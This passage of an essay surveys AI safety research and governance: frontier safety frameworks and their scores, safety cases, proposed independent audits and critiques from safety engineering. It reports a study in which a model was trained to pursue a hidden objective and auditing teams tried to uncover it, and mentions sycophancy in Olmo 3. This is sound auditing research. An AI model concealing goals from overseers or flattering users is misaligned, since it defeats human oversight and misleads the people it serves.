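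Anthropic seems to have continued its research on deliberately flawed models. In March 2025, its researchers and outside colleagues published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, for which they had trained a model to pursue a hidden goal. Delaney and colleagues had expected that Anthropic might continue such research despite the incentives, because it had pioneered the work. Their forecast for safety by design looks better. Even Britain's Safeguarded AI programme, the best-known public effort in the area, has moved away from its original aim. Checking the forecast properly would require a new count by the same rules.

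### What outsiders can test

The experiment with the hidden objective also suggested that access matters. Four teams tried to find out what was wrong with the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. The three teams that could examine its weights and training data found the hidden goal. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, did not. Four teams are too few to measure the effect of access, but most academics who study a leading commercial model have the same access as the fourth team.

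Without a model's weights, an academic can't run a neural network verifier on it, examine its internal activity or try a new training method on it. The public version may also differ from the one that matters most. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 says they are the same model with different safeguards. Fable, which is available for general use, has extra safeguards that prevent certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. An outsider who tests Fable can't easily tell whether the model or its safeguards prevented a harmful answer.

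Academics can study open-weight models, which anyone can download. Bengio and colleagues found in late 2025 that these were less than a year behind the leading closed models. That gap is small enough for many experiments, but a method that works on an open model may not work on a more capable one with different training.

Cost is a separate obstacle. The largest models cost tens of millions of dollars or more to train, so a university can't test an idea that requires training one from scratch. DPO avoided this problem because researchers could show that it worked on a small model, and Meta could then try it on one almost 70 times as large. Methods for problems that appear only in the most capable models can't be shown to work on a small model first, so an academic may have to persuade a company to run the experiment without much evidence that it is worthwhile.

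### Company safety frameworks

Developers have no agreed standard for deciding when a model is safe enough. By late 2025, at least 12 companies had published frameworks describing the dangers they test for and what they will do if a model becomes too dangerous. The tests are often inconclusive. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each added protections to new models in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that the models might help someone make biological weapons.

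In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the non-profit SaferAI used 65 weighted criteria to compare 12 frameworks with practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The researchers also combined the best score any company achieved on each criterion into a "peer ceiling", the score a company could reach by copying its competitors.

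| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Aviation has a numerical target for catastrophic failures, while the companies' frameworks often use words such as "severe" without a way to measure them. Most companies also scored near zero on looking for dangers nobody had identified in advance. Many reserved the right to decide later about important steps such as a pause, and several measured risk relative to their competitors. If every company measured risk that way, they could all lower their standards together.

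The scores call for caution because SaferAI measured the frameworks against its own adaptation of practices elsewhere, and the scoring involved judgement. The researchers looked at what companies had promised, so a company with careful engineers and a vague document would score badly. They also acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Still, the peer ceiling shows that many of the missing commitments are possible, because at least one competitor has already made them.

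California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for breaking it. The threat of a fine could improve compliance, but it also gives companies a reason to promise little. An authority can more easily prove that a company broke a numerical limit than that it failed to do what was "appropriate".

### Safety cases and audits

A framework sets out how a company will make decisions, whereas a safety case is an argument that a particular system is safe enough. Stelling and colleagues describe several arguments a language model developer can make: that the model isn't capable of serious harm, that protective measures would prevent the harm, or that the model is unlikely to attempt it.

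The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 contains a short argument of this type. It states that Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had judged to pose very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 shows no new worrying properties related to that risk. Comparing a new model with an older one saves work, but the conclusion depends on the older assessment, which may have missed a fault that the new model shares.

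Outsiders can't check most of the evidence behind such an argument. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors check it, with access to confidential information about models, training and the company's decisions. The lowest of their four assurance levels, AAL-1, corresponds to the best current practice and is their recommended minimum for developers of the most capable models. AAL-2 requires more access and relies less on the company's statements, and is meant as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At the highest level, AAL-4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out audits at AAL-3 or AAL-4.

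Audits would face the same problem as proofs, since a company may change its model soon after the audit ends. Brundage and colleagues warn that findings can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each audit to list the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and to expire when those conditions change. Automatic checks would run between full audits.

Payment is another difficulty, because an auditor that depends on a company's fees may hesitate to criticise it. The proposal therefore calls for standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties and research into other ways to pay auditors. Some of the people behind the proposal work for organisations that already test, insure or certify products, and they could benefit from a larger market. That is a reason for somebody else to define what a good audit is, although it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

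Academic methods could become more valuable under such a system. An auditor with access to the weights could use interpretability tools that an ordinary academic can't apply to a closed model. Auditors would also need measures they can compare between companies, which would give researchers a reason to keep their benchmarks up to date.

### Safety engineering terms without the methods

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf argues that AI developers have adopted the vocabulary of her field without the work that gives it meaning. She objects in particular to equating "alignment" with safety. Alignment means that a system does what people want. An engineer would call that meeting a requirement, and a system can meet its requirements and still hurt somebody.

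Her example is a car that has to get into the correct lane before a turn, which is a requirement about the car's purpose. A safety requirement might add that the car must not cross into a lane if doing so would force other road users to brake, accelerate or swerve too sharply. Engineers identify this safety requirement by asking who could be harmed when the car does its job.

Khlaaf also criticises the use of methods designed for hardware, such as failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers examine how each part of a machine could fail. This method suits parts that wear out at a known rate, but software fails because of its design, and fails in the same way whenever the same conditions occur. The sycophancy in Olmo 3 fits this description, since it came from the training data and no component had broken.

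Khlaaf recommends that developers define an operational design domain, as makers of automated cars do, and assess the risks within it. This is practical for a chatbot that answers questions about train tickets. But developers promise customers that they can use a general model for almost anything, so a precise list of permitted uses would exclude much of what customers pay for. Khlaaf thinks nobody can properly assess the risks of a general model because it lacks such limits. A developer may reply that it can assess a few of the worst dangers without listing every use, which is roughly what the frameworks attempt.

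Her paper is older than the frameworks, but the low scores for setting limits and looking for unknown dangers suggest that much of its criticism still applies. Companies have adopted thresholds, risk assessments and safety cases in name, but have only begun to do the measurement that other industries expect.

### Influence without direct adoption

Some people think academic research contributes far more than a list of adopted methods suggests, because ideas change as they spread. A developer that trains a model to refuse harmful requests may use no code or mathematics from the work on photographs, yet it still finds failures and trains on them, as that work did. Companies and universities also build on each other's methods. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind introduced RLHF for modern neural networks, a university team simplified it, and companies then modified the simpler version.

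Universities also train the people who make decisions at companies. Aleksander Mądry, the MIT professor whose team developed the standard form of adversarial training, became head of OpenAI's preparedness team in 2023. Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, who helped develop randomized smoothing, joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and became chair of its safety committee, which can delay a release. Kolter has had a good deal of influence on language models, although by a strict count his robustness certificates have had almost none.

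Academia's size strengthens this argument. Suppose 90,000 academics work on AI, 1% of their work is relevant to the safety of advanced models, and this work is a fifth as useful as research aimed directly at safety. Academia would still contribute as much as 180 full-time safety researchers. These numbers are guesses, and if the relevant share were 0.1%, the total would fall to 18.

Critics of the argument doubt that different kinds of research can be added together. A model needs suitable goals and has to pursue them reliably. If thousands of academics improve reliability while hardly anyone works on the goals, the result may be a model that reliably does the wrong thing. Universities have strong reasons to work on problems with a clear benchmark, and there isn't one for deciding what a model should refuse to do.

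It is also hard to know what companies would have done without academic help. Meta had good reason to look for a cheaper alternative to reinforcement learning, and its own researchers might have found DPO a year or two later. Academic help probably mattered more for tests of social bias or dangerous advice, because a company gains less from publishing a test that its own product may fail.
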